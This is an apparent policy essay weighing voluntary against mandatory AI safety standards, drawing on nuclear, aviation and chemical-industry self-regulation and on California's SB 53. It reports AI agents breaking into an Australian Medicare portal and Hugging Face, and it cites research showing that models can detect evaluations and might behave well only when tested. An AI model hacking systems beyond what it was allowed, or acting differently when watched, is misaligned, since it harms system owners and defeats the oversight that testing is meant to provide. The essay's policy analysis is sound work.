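None of the four layers, as reported, requires companies to notify the people or organisations that a model has harmed. This is a serious omission, because Services Australia couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about, and any criminal who found the same flaw that summer could have used it. If the Accord had required companies to warn a system's owner within 72 hours of discovering a break-in, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The agency would still not have known for the first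 55 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the break-in.

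## The case for opt-in standards

A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours would be easy to write into law. Supporters of opt-in standards argue that most of AI safety is harder, because nobody is sure of the right rule, and it may be out of date by the time a legislature agrees on it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Officials and companies can write and change voluntary standards faster than a legislature can pass or amend a law.
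2. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they share more when they don't fear penalties.
3. The science of testing AI models is too immature to fix in law.
4. Mandatory rules would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones, or favour large companies over small ones.

House Speaker Mike Johnson comes closest to making the whole case, though he has said little about testing. The White House shares his conclusion. In March 2026 it asked Congress for no new body to oversee AI, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). The positions of the AI companies' heads are less clear. Basu reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the Accord meeting, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict". But two weeks earlier, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that the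 four biggest AI labs endorsed slowing their own work.

### Speed

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the framework for early government access, and they met the deadline. The European Union's AI Act took far longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. ChatGPT came out after the proposal, and lawmakers had to add rules for such models during the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the act's other rules, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

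A House task force worked on AI for most of 2024 and published its ideas for legislation that December. On the day of the Accord, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that much of what Congress produced that year was already obsolete because the labs were so far ahead, according to his office's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026).

The comparison with Europe makes the June order look better than it should, though. The order led to a secret, optional document in 60 days, while NIST took 18 months to write the Risk Management Framework in public. California's legislature took about nine months to pass its September 2025 law, although a bill the governor vetoed the year before had dealt with some of the same issues. Officials seem to have saved much of their time under the June order by skipping public debate. The Accord probably took only weeks, and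 it is vague as a result.

Supporters can reply that the ability to revise a standard matters more than its first draft. The NSA can move its threshold as soon as models improve, while Congress may not return to a subject for decades. That is an advantage for technical details, but old laws can work well if their wording is general, and a law that forbids a harmful act stays useful longer than one that prescribes a test. Section 4 of the June order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and the main hacking statute it cites dates from 1986.

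Companies can also loosen a voluntary policy as quickly as they can tighten it, and several have loosened their promises to pause. So the first premise is a good reason to keep test scores and thresholds out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out simple duties that would rarely need changing.

### What developers know and what they will share

Johnson told CNN in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier". Few people would dispute that. OpenAI learned from its own records that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, four weeks before anyone in Australia found out. People disagree about whether companies share more of what they know when they face no penalties.

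Aviation offers the best test. In December 1974 a TWA airliner on approach to Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly cleared the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report their own mistakes without punishment. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's staff remove identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional mistake usually avoids a fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000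 a year in recent years.

This is strong evidence that people report more when they trust the recipient and don't expect punishment, but poor evidence that mandatory rules are unnecessary. The offer attracts pilots because filing a report is a way to avoid punishment by the FAA. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a separate rule requires aircraft operators to notify federal investigators of an accident immediately. An AI company that faces no penalty gains nothing from a promise to waive it. OpenAI had no American fine to fear over the Medicare break-in, and it was still slow to report it.

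A pilot can also file an aviation report without asking the airline, whereas AI companies, not their employees, decide what to tell CAISI. A similar confidential channel might have suited the two OpenAI employees who warned their executives about poor monitoring. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, mentions research on how the reporting systems of nuclear power and aviation could serve as models for reporting AI accidents and near misses.

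Supporters of opt-in standards have a good argument in the export letter to Anthropic, which the company received even though it had let the government help test Fable's safeguards. The letter may have been unrelated to what the testers learned, but CAISI could reassure other developers by promising not to share test results for use in enforcement. Only Congress could bind the whole government to such a promise, so even this part of an opt-in approach may need a law.

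Johnson himself doesn't want companies to be free of all penalties. When asked about liability on the morning of the Accord, he said product liability law would keep "everybody in check" (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from reporting problems, because a candid report about a near miss helps the next person who sues.

If developers understand the danger best, as this argument assumes, their requests for outside help also deserve weight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in September proposing slower development and more safety measures, and several other AI leaders agreed with him. Johnson replied that the companies had no consensus on what the guardrails should be and could halt their work at any time. David Sacks also wanted the labs to pace themselves without the government. The lack of consensus is a fair reason not to rush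 a bill through Congress. But in suggesting that companies simply stop, Johnson ignores what a company stands to lose if its rivals carry on.

### Tests that are too immature to enact

The third premise has the most direct research behind it. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 72% is really better than one that scores 70%, or whether a model that scores just under a legal limit of 20% is really under it.

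Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass a legally required test and still be dangerous.

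The science of evaluating models for dangerous capabilities is very young. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, called it no more than a year old, which is a slight underestimate because the paper he treats as its beginning was then almost two years old. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, sees a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma: governments can still change a technology's course early on, when they don't know enough to choose well, but by the time they know more, the technology is too widespread to change easily.

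However, Congress can pass a law that leaves technical details, such as the choice of test, to an outside body. Weak tests are just as much a problem for voluntary schemes. The Accord's external auditor must use the same benchmarks as a government inspector would.

A supporter of opt-in standards might answer that a broad duty to test adequately leaves companies guessing what a court will accept, so they will respond with paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) partly supports this concern, although it argues for stronger liability. It draws on nuclear power to warn against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures". The danger is real, but it is greatest where the law requires a judgement about a model's abilities. Checking whether a company hired an outside auditor or reported a break-in does not depend on better benchmarks.

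### China and small companies

Johnson has said that China "will overlap us" if the government regulates AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). But politicians can also use China to argue for legislation. In March, Johnson and other House Republican leaders cited the need to "beat China in the global AI race" as a reason for Congress to act on the White House's plan for a national AI law that would override state laws (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026).

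Nobody seems to have measured how much an American safety law would slow frontier developers, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. If American models are eight months ahead, which is how far CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed, a law that delayed every American release by 30 days would cut the lead in released products to about seven months. The lead would then stay there, because developers would keep working on their next models during the wait. A law that slowed research itself by 10% would do more harm. It would shrink the lead by 2.4 months in the first two years, and the loss would keep growing.

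A delay takes the same amount of time whether it is voluntary or mandatory. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some in the industry wanted to cut the early-access period in the draft of the June order from 90 days to 14, so they evidently thought that even an optional review could be burdensome. It therefore makes sense to worry about the length and kind of delay, and a short mandatory review could do less damage than a long voluntary one.

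Since August 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of their American competitors, which suggests that compulsory checks before release are not always ruinous. It doesn't show that thorough safety testing would be a light burden, because the Chinese rules mainly concern political content.

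There is better evidence that rules can favour large firms. Garrett Johnson and colleagues, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's privacy law took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European users. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A complicated AI law could plausibly have a similar effect, though legislators can exempt small companies, and California placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

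Informal schemes also favour large firms by giving them more access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited the framework for early access before smaller developers could see it, and more than a dozen chief executives attended the White House meeting on the Accord (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). A start-up with 30 employees can read a statute and comment on a proposed regulation, but it can't expect an invitation to a meeting like that. Supporters can fairly reply that an opt-in standard needn't be secret and that a small company can decline to adopt it. NIST's framework fits that description, but the framework under the June order doesn't.

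### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

The best precedent for the opt-in case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American power companies founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because they saw that one company's accident could ruin them all. In 1975, Congress had already made every operator share the cost of any very large accident, but as Trout points out, the companies created no common safety body until after the meltdown.

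Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other power companies visits each plant. The team compares the plant with standards that cover 15 areas and often go further than federal rules, then gives it an overall numerical score, according to INPO's *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2025). It also writes up serious gaps as areas for improvement, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes. The reports are confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly.

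A poor inspection result can cost a company money. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to INPO members and takes the inspection reports into account when setting its prices. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to do that, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), but a suspended company would have struggled to get insurance. James Ellis, who headed INPO at the time, later listed insurance rates, numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons it works.

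The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up this system with its own inspections and the power to revoke plants' licences. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out. Trout recounts that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

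Plants have improved a lot since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical reactor produced 63% of its possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO was not the only cause. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and power companies earned more from plants that ran without interruption. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had been growing for years, and inspections by both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

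The AI schemes have few of INPO's main features:

| Feature | Nuclear power | AI schemes in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by peers | Engineers from other companies help to inspect each plant about every two years | None required. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 by choice |
| Ratings | Each plant gets a confidential score against common standards | No common score for safety controls. CAISI tests what models can do |
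| Insurance consequences | Results affect prices, and the industry's insurer requires membership | None in the Accord, the testing agreements or the June order |
| A regulator behind the scheme | The NRC inspects plants and can revoke licences | No AI regulator. Officials can sometimes use other powers, such as export controls |

Companies could add the first two features without a new law. They already plan to meet regularly under the Accord, and could agree to send engineers to inspect each other's companies and score the results. Trout saw a possible beginning in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, but thought it had "a very long way to go". Rivalry would make inspections harder than they were for the power companies. Most of those served separate areas in 1979, so they lost no customers by showing a neighbour their faults, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the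 same customers. Inspections would also cost money. INPO spends about $110 million a year, 11 times CAISI's budget, on fewer than 100 reactors.

Insurance would be harder to arrange. Trout found that insurers have begun to cover small and medium-sized AI accidents but not catastrophes. He expects optimistic founders to underestimate the risk of rare disasters and buy too little cover, so he wants the government to require it. His employer could profit from such a rule, but his reasoning is sound.

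The lack of a regulator matters most. Trout cites earlier research on INPO arguing that the steady threat of stricter regulation keeps the industry's self-policing going. Johnson made a mild threat of this kind when he mentioned "consequences" for AI companies that fall short, but he also hoped that the guardrails would be voluntary, and the White House doesn't want a new regulator. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the June order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". The same issue arose in the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. A co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill said the commission might recommend a body like INPO, but in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*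 (2010).

INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined even INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit, and a former NRC official thought newcomers were more likely to see the institute as red tape. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join as a member, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A start-up that never joins will still need a licence from the NRC to run a commercial reactor, whereas a new AI developer that stayed out of a similar body could release its model without needing approval.

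## The case for mandatory standards

Supporters of mandatory standards worry about the developer that never joins a voluntary scheme, and almost as much about the one that joins and then cuts corners. Their argument also has four premises:

1. Competition rewards companies that skip safety work.
2. Much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk.
3. The companies that most need a standard can stay out of a voluntary one.
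4. Outsiders with no right to inspect a company can't tell whether it complies.

Critics of the Accord usually make one or two of these points. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made the first two in a single sentence quoted by Duball. He blamed "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions whose consequences the American people bear, and called for regulation and robust legal liability. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, came closer to the fourth in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), where he objected that the Accord lets companies define how much oversight they get.

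### Why a company might skip its tests

Take two imaginary developers, Marlowe and Larkfield, each about to release a model. Thorough testing costs money and several weeks. Their profits, in billions of dollars, depend on what both of them do:

| | Larkfield tests | Larkfield skips |
|---|---|---|
| Marlowe tests | 6 each | Marlowe 2, Larkfield 8 |
| Marlowe skips | Marlowe 8, Larkfield 2 | 3 each |

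Marlowe doesn't know whether Larkfield will test, but it earns more by skipping either way. If Larkfield tests, Marlowe earns 6 by testing and 8 by skipping, because it reaches the market first. If Larkfield skips, Marlowe earns 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. Larkfield faces the same figures, so both companies skip and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that skips its tests 3, and always finds out. If its rival tests, a company still earns 6 by testing but now earns 5 by skipping; if its rival skips, it still earns 2 by testing but now earns nothing by skipping. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the fine, and each earns twice as much as before. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for a rule that binds it, as long as the rule also binds its rivals.

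A real regulator will miss some offenders. If it catches half of them, the expected fine is only 1.5, and a company that skips testing while its rival tests still earns 6.5 on average, more than the 6 it would earn by testing. To deter skipping, the expected fine has to exceed 2, the amount a company gains by skipping when its rival tests. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, which is over twice the most that either company can earn. Better inspection will often be more practical than a bigger fine.

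Opponents of a mandate can reasonably reply that any expected loss above 2 would have the same effect as the fine, whether it came from hospitals refusing to buy untested models or a court making Marlowe pay for an accident. The industry already worries about lawsuits. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, Duball reported.

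Companies also deal with each other repeatedly. If Larkfield skips one test and Marlowe responds by skipping all its own tests from then on, Larkfield gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. Skipping the test therefore leaves Larkfield worse off unless it values each round at less than 40% of the one before.

But customers, courts and rivals can only react to a skipped test if they learn about it. Australian officials heard about the Medicare break-in because OpenAI told them. The threat of retaliation also does not deter a company that thinks winning one round will put it ahead for good, and some developers talk about advanced AI that way.

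The payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but people inside the companies describe a similar dilemma. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares it with three other letters and finds it the most explicit about competition, which its signatories blame for holding back work on safety and coordination. Companies have given the same reason for loosening their promises to pause, but employees who sign an open letter have less motive to blame rivals than a company that has just dropped a promise.

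The first premise is strongest for expensive precautions, such as delaying a release by two months. A company that skipped a test to save only a day and a few thousand dollars would gain almost nothing over its rival, so fairly weak pressure from customers might be enough to make it run the test.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The second premise doesn't depend on the first. If the table were changed so that the two companies earned 7 each when both skip testing, they would no longer be in a trap. Both would do better if neither tested than if both did, so they would agree never to test. An industry pact can help companies end a race that hurts them all, but it gives them no reason to stop doing something that hurts only other people.

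A dangerous model can harm people who aren't its customers. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used a chatbot. A customer can at least read a safety report and choose another supplier, but the patient has no contract to cancel and probably doesn't know which model the attacker used.

Liability law is the usual answer to harm of this kind. A company that must pay for all the damage it does has a reason to take care, even when the victims had no say. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $10 million on preventing a disaster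 that would justify spending up to $1 billion. Liability works much better for smaller accidents, which a large company can afford to pay for, so the case for a mandate is weaker there.

A more awkward objection is that safety rules also harm people who never agreed to them. If a mandatory review delays a model that would have helped to find a new drug, some patients will get the drug later, without having been consulted. The second premise therefore shows only that somebody other than the developer should weigh the risks against the benefits, not that the rules should be strict. An elected legislature has a better claim to make that judgment than a company's board.

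### Staying out, or joining and doing little

xAI signed none of the 2023 pledges and later got poor safety grades, which fits the third premise well. But xAI signed the Accord in 2026, and nobody has shown that Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't, are more careless than the companies that did. Supporters of opt-in schemes can also point out that an American mandate wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory at home.

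A law could still cover any company that sells access to its models in the United States. It would have much less effect on models that people download and run themselves, which the voluntary early-access framework also excludes. High membership in a voluntary scheme is less reassuring here than in most industries, because one careless developer may be enough to make a dangerous model available to any criminal who wants it.

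Companies may also sign up to voluntary commitments and then not follow through. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to regulate themselves from 1993 to 2003. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Plants were more likely to keep them when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.

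The same research also found that plants followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment, which supports the case for voluntary standards. Routine inspection of everyone seems to make companies more likely to keep their promises, but they may be less likely to keep a promise that officials extract with a threat. This is a reason to doubt pledges that a developer makes because it fears an export letter.

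### What an outsider can check

CAISI tests companies' models by agreement, and the Accord's signatories have promised to use an external auditor or evaluator. Defenders of voluntary standards can therefore fairly argue that verification doesn't require a law.

Access by consent is weak because the company sets the limits. It can offer a week instead of a month, withhold its logs, or choose a less inquisitive evaluator next time. Evaluators have complained about this. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that do independent testing, published a letter with more than 200 signatures on the minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. According to Pielemeier, the letter calls for the conditions of credible evaluation to be increasingly standardised, codified and enforced. Evaluators would gain work from such rules, but they also know best what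 companies have refused to show them.

Even a right to inspect would only let inspectors check whether a company ran a test, kept its logs or reported an incident, not whether the test was any good.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The best historical evidence comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Its American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt them.

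The codes described what a company should have in place but set no results for it to achieve. For example, a member needed a programme for reducing pollution but chose its own target. It also graded its own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the codes, but it never did in the first decade.

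*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether companies in the programme cleaned up faster than similar companies outside it. The study followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's emissions by how toxic the chemicals were, then compared the total with what was normal for a plant of that size making that kind of product.

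In King and Lenox's main analysis, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about concluding that membership did harm, but were more confident that it hadn't helped. A later study estimated that, from 1988 to 2001, members' toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% above that of comparable plants.

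Two of the details are relevant to AI. First, companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. The third premise is therefore too simple, because the companies that most need a standard may rush to sign it, either to get help or to be associated with reputable companies. Second, non-members began to improve faster after the programme started, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that public pressure may have shifted to non-members.

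Membership in the programme does seem to have reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

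The second premise plausibly explains the contrast. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, so a manager has good reason to use what the programme teaches about preventing one. Toxic emissions mostly affect people outside the company. King and Lenox made a related comparison with fishermen, who suffer directly if they overfish. Chemical companies instead shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion rather than reducing pollution. If the same pattern holds in AI, voluntary standards should be reasonably good at preventing failures that annoy paying customers and bad at preventing harm to everyone else.

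### What changed when outsiders began to certify members

Critics had long complained that nobody checked compliance. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), a campaign group called the Public Interest Research Group phoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of the plants could or would supply the information.

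The industry responded to the research by saying that it had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In June 2002 the association had approved outside certification for the whole programme. From 2005, members had to obtain this certification, with the first round due by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years.

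Third-party certification made no measurable difference in two studies, although it seems to be exactly what the critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

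The American Chemistry Council still reports progress in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), with nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergoing third-party audits and hazardous air pollutants down 6% since 2017. Without figures for companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

These results count against the third layer of the Accord, which also adds an outside check to controls that each company designs for itself. They are also a problem for supporters of a mandate, because a law that only required companies to hire an auditor might achieve as little. Another possible explanation for the lack of effect is that binding regulation had caught up with Responsible Care by 2002, so the certifiers may have had little left to improve.

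A bigger gap in the evidence is that members and non-members were all subject to the same environmental laws, so the studies show what a voluntary programme added to regulation, not how well regulation works. King and Lenox thought effective self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", such as the regulator that backs the nuclear industry's inspections. King later accepted, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business, that campaign groups could also apply pressure if somebody impartial checked compliance.

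King and Lenox's study depended on a federal law that had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents in a common format would be valuable for the data alone, even if Congress left everything else voluntary.

### Whether a regulator would do better

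Showing that voluntary schemes fail isn't enough to justify a mandate, because regulators fail too.

Regulators may lack the expertise. An office with CAISI's budget can't match the knowledge of companies that spend billions on their models, and an official who doesn't understand a model may forbid something harmless or overlook something dangerous. Congress can address this, as it did with medicines. In 1992 it let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies for reviewing their products. The agency used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers and reached decisions faster.

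Those fees also show how an industry might capture its regulator. Critics of the drug fees have long argued that an agency may adopt companies' views if it relies on them for money, information and its staff's next jobs. AI companies could also offer officials salaries that no government can match. But voluntary schemes are hardly safer, since companies often write them. At a G7 summit in 2026, AI executives proposed to share some oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer on condition that governments and civil society helped write the standards. A formal rule must also be published, and people who think an agency has favoured the industry can challenge the rule in court, which they cannot do with a pledge.

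Compliance can become a formality even when audits are mandatory. Gujarat, in western India, had for years required heavily polluting factories to have an outside audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported dirty plants as clean. Around 2010 the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. Changing who picked the auditor, who paid and who checked the readings made the audits work, and Congress could adopt all three measures for AI.

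Finally, rules go out of date. Congress can leave the details to an agency, but agencies fall behind too. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, and the agency has often missed the deadline and acted only after someone sued. Five years would be far too long for AI, so this is a strong objection to any mandate that names particular tests.

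### Company leaders and voters who want binding rules

Some of the people a mandate would bind have asked for one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published two weeks before the Accord, reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. Of the companies, OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic had said in June that a statute should let the government block unsafe releases. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation on the day of the Accord.

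The game between Marlowe and Larkfield gives an innocent explanation for these requests, but there are less flattering ones. A large company may want a law because it can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a small rival can't. It may also call for one because it risks little by doing so while Congress shows no sign of passing it. A company's support for a particular bill that includes penalties is much better evidence of what it wants than a general call for regulation.

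Polls show broad public support for mandatory rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. A Harvard poll, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test.

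Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose "independent safety standards", so the exact percentages don't mean much. The Quinnipiac question is better than most because it mentions a downside, though a vague one. Respondents might answer differently if they had to choose between a specific rule and a specific delay.

Voluntary pledges can also weaken support for a law. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes a study in which researchers asked people how they felt about stricter government rules once companies had begun to regulate themselves, and used the answers in simulations. With no self-regulation, supporters of government rules came out ahead in 68% of cases. That fell to 4% when many companies adopted strict measures and to 16% when many adopted weak ones, so how many companies took part mattered more than how strict the measures were.

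The Accord is broad enough to work in this way, but there was no sign of such an effect three weeks later. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reported on 21 October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. Respondents trusted independent experts most to regulate AI, ahead of the government and the industry.

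## Legal duties and arrangements that combine them with opt-in standards

A pollster can ask whether people want "regulation" as if it were one choice. A legislature that writes a safety law for AI has to make at least four:

1. whether a company must have a safety plan at all
2. who decides what the plan says
3. who checks that the company follows it
4. what happens if it doesn't.

An arrangement can be binding in some respects and voluntary in others. Responsible Care required chemical companies to have plans but let them grade themselves. The Accord lets its signatories choose both the content and the auditor, and sets no consequence for a breach. For medicines, the government makes the final decision on nearly everything. The binding rules that now apply to American frontier developers fall between those extremes, and the larger companies were already voluntarily doing much of what the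 rules require.

### California's law and the two that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that SB 53 and similar bills in other states shared a core of transparency rules and departed from SB 1047's most disputed parts, such as liability for developers.

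The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the same line as in Biden's 2023 order. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these companies must:

- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, outside evaluators and the security of model weights
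- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

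The largest difference from a White House pledge is that a company must also follow its own framework. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, misses a report or misleads the public about its safety work. But the company may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could drop a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and comply with the law by explaining why.

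The attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. A company that writes its own framework can word its commitments so that they are hard to break.

The summer's break-ins exposed a bigger gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the OpenAI hack fell outside SB 53, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls a mistake. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a company must report a model escaping control only if someone dies or is injured, if the harm is catastrophic (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), or if the model deceives its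 developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal apparently met none of these conditions. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped the Australians, because OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in and any report would have gone to California officials.

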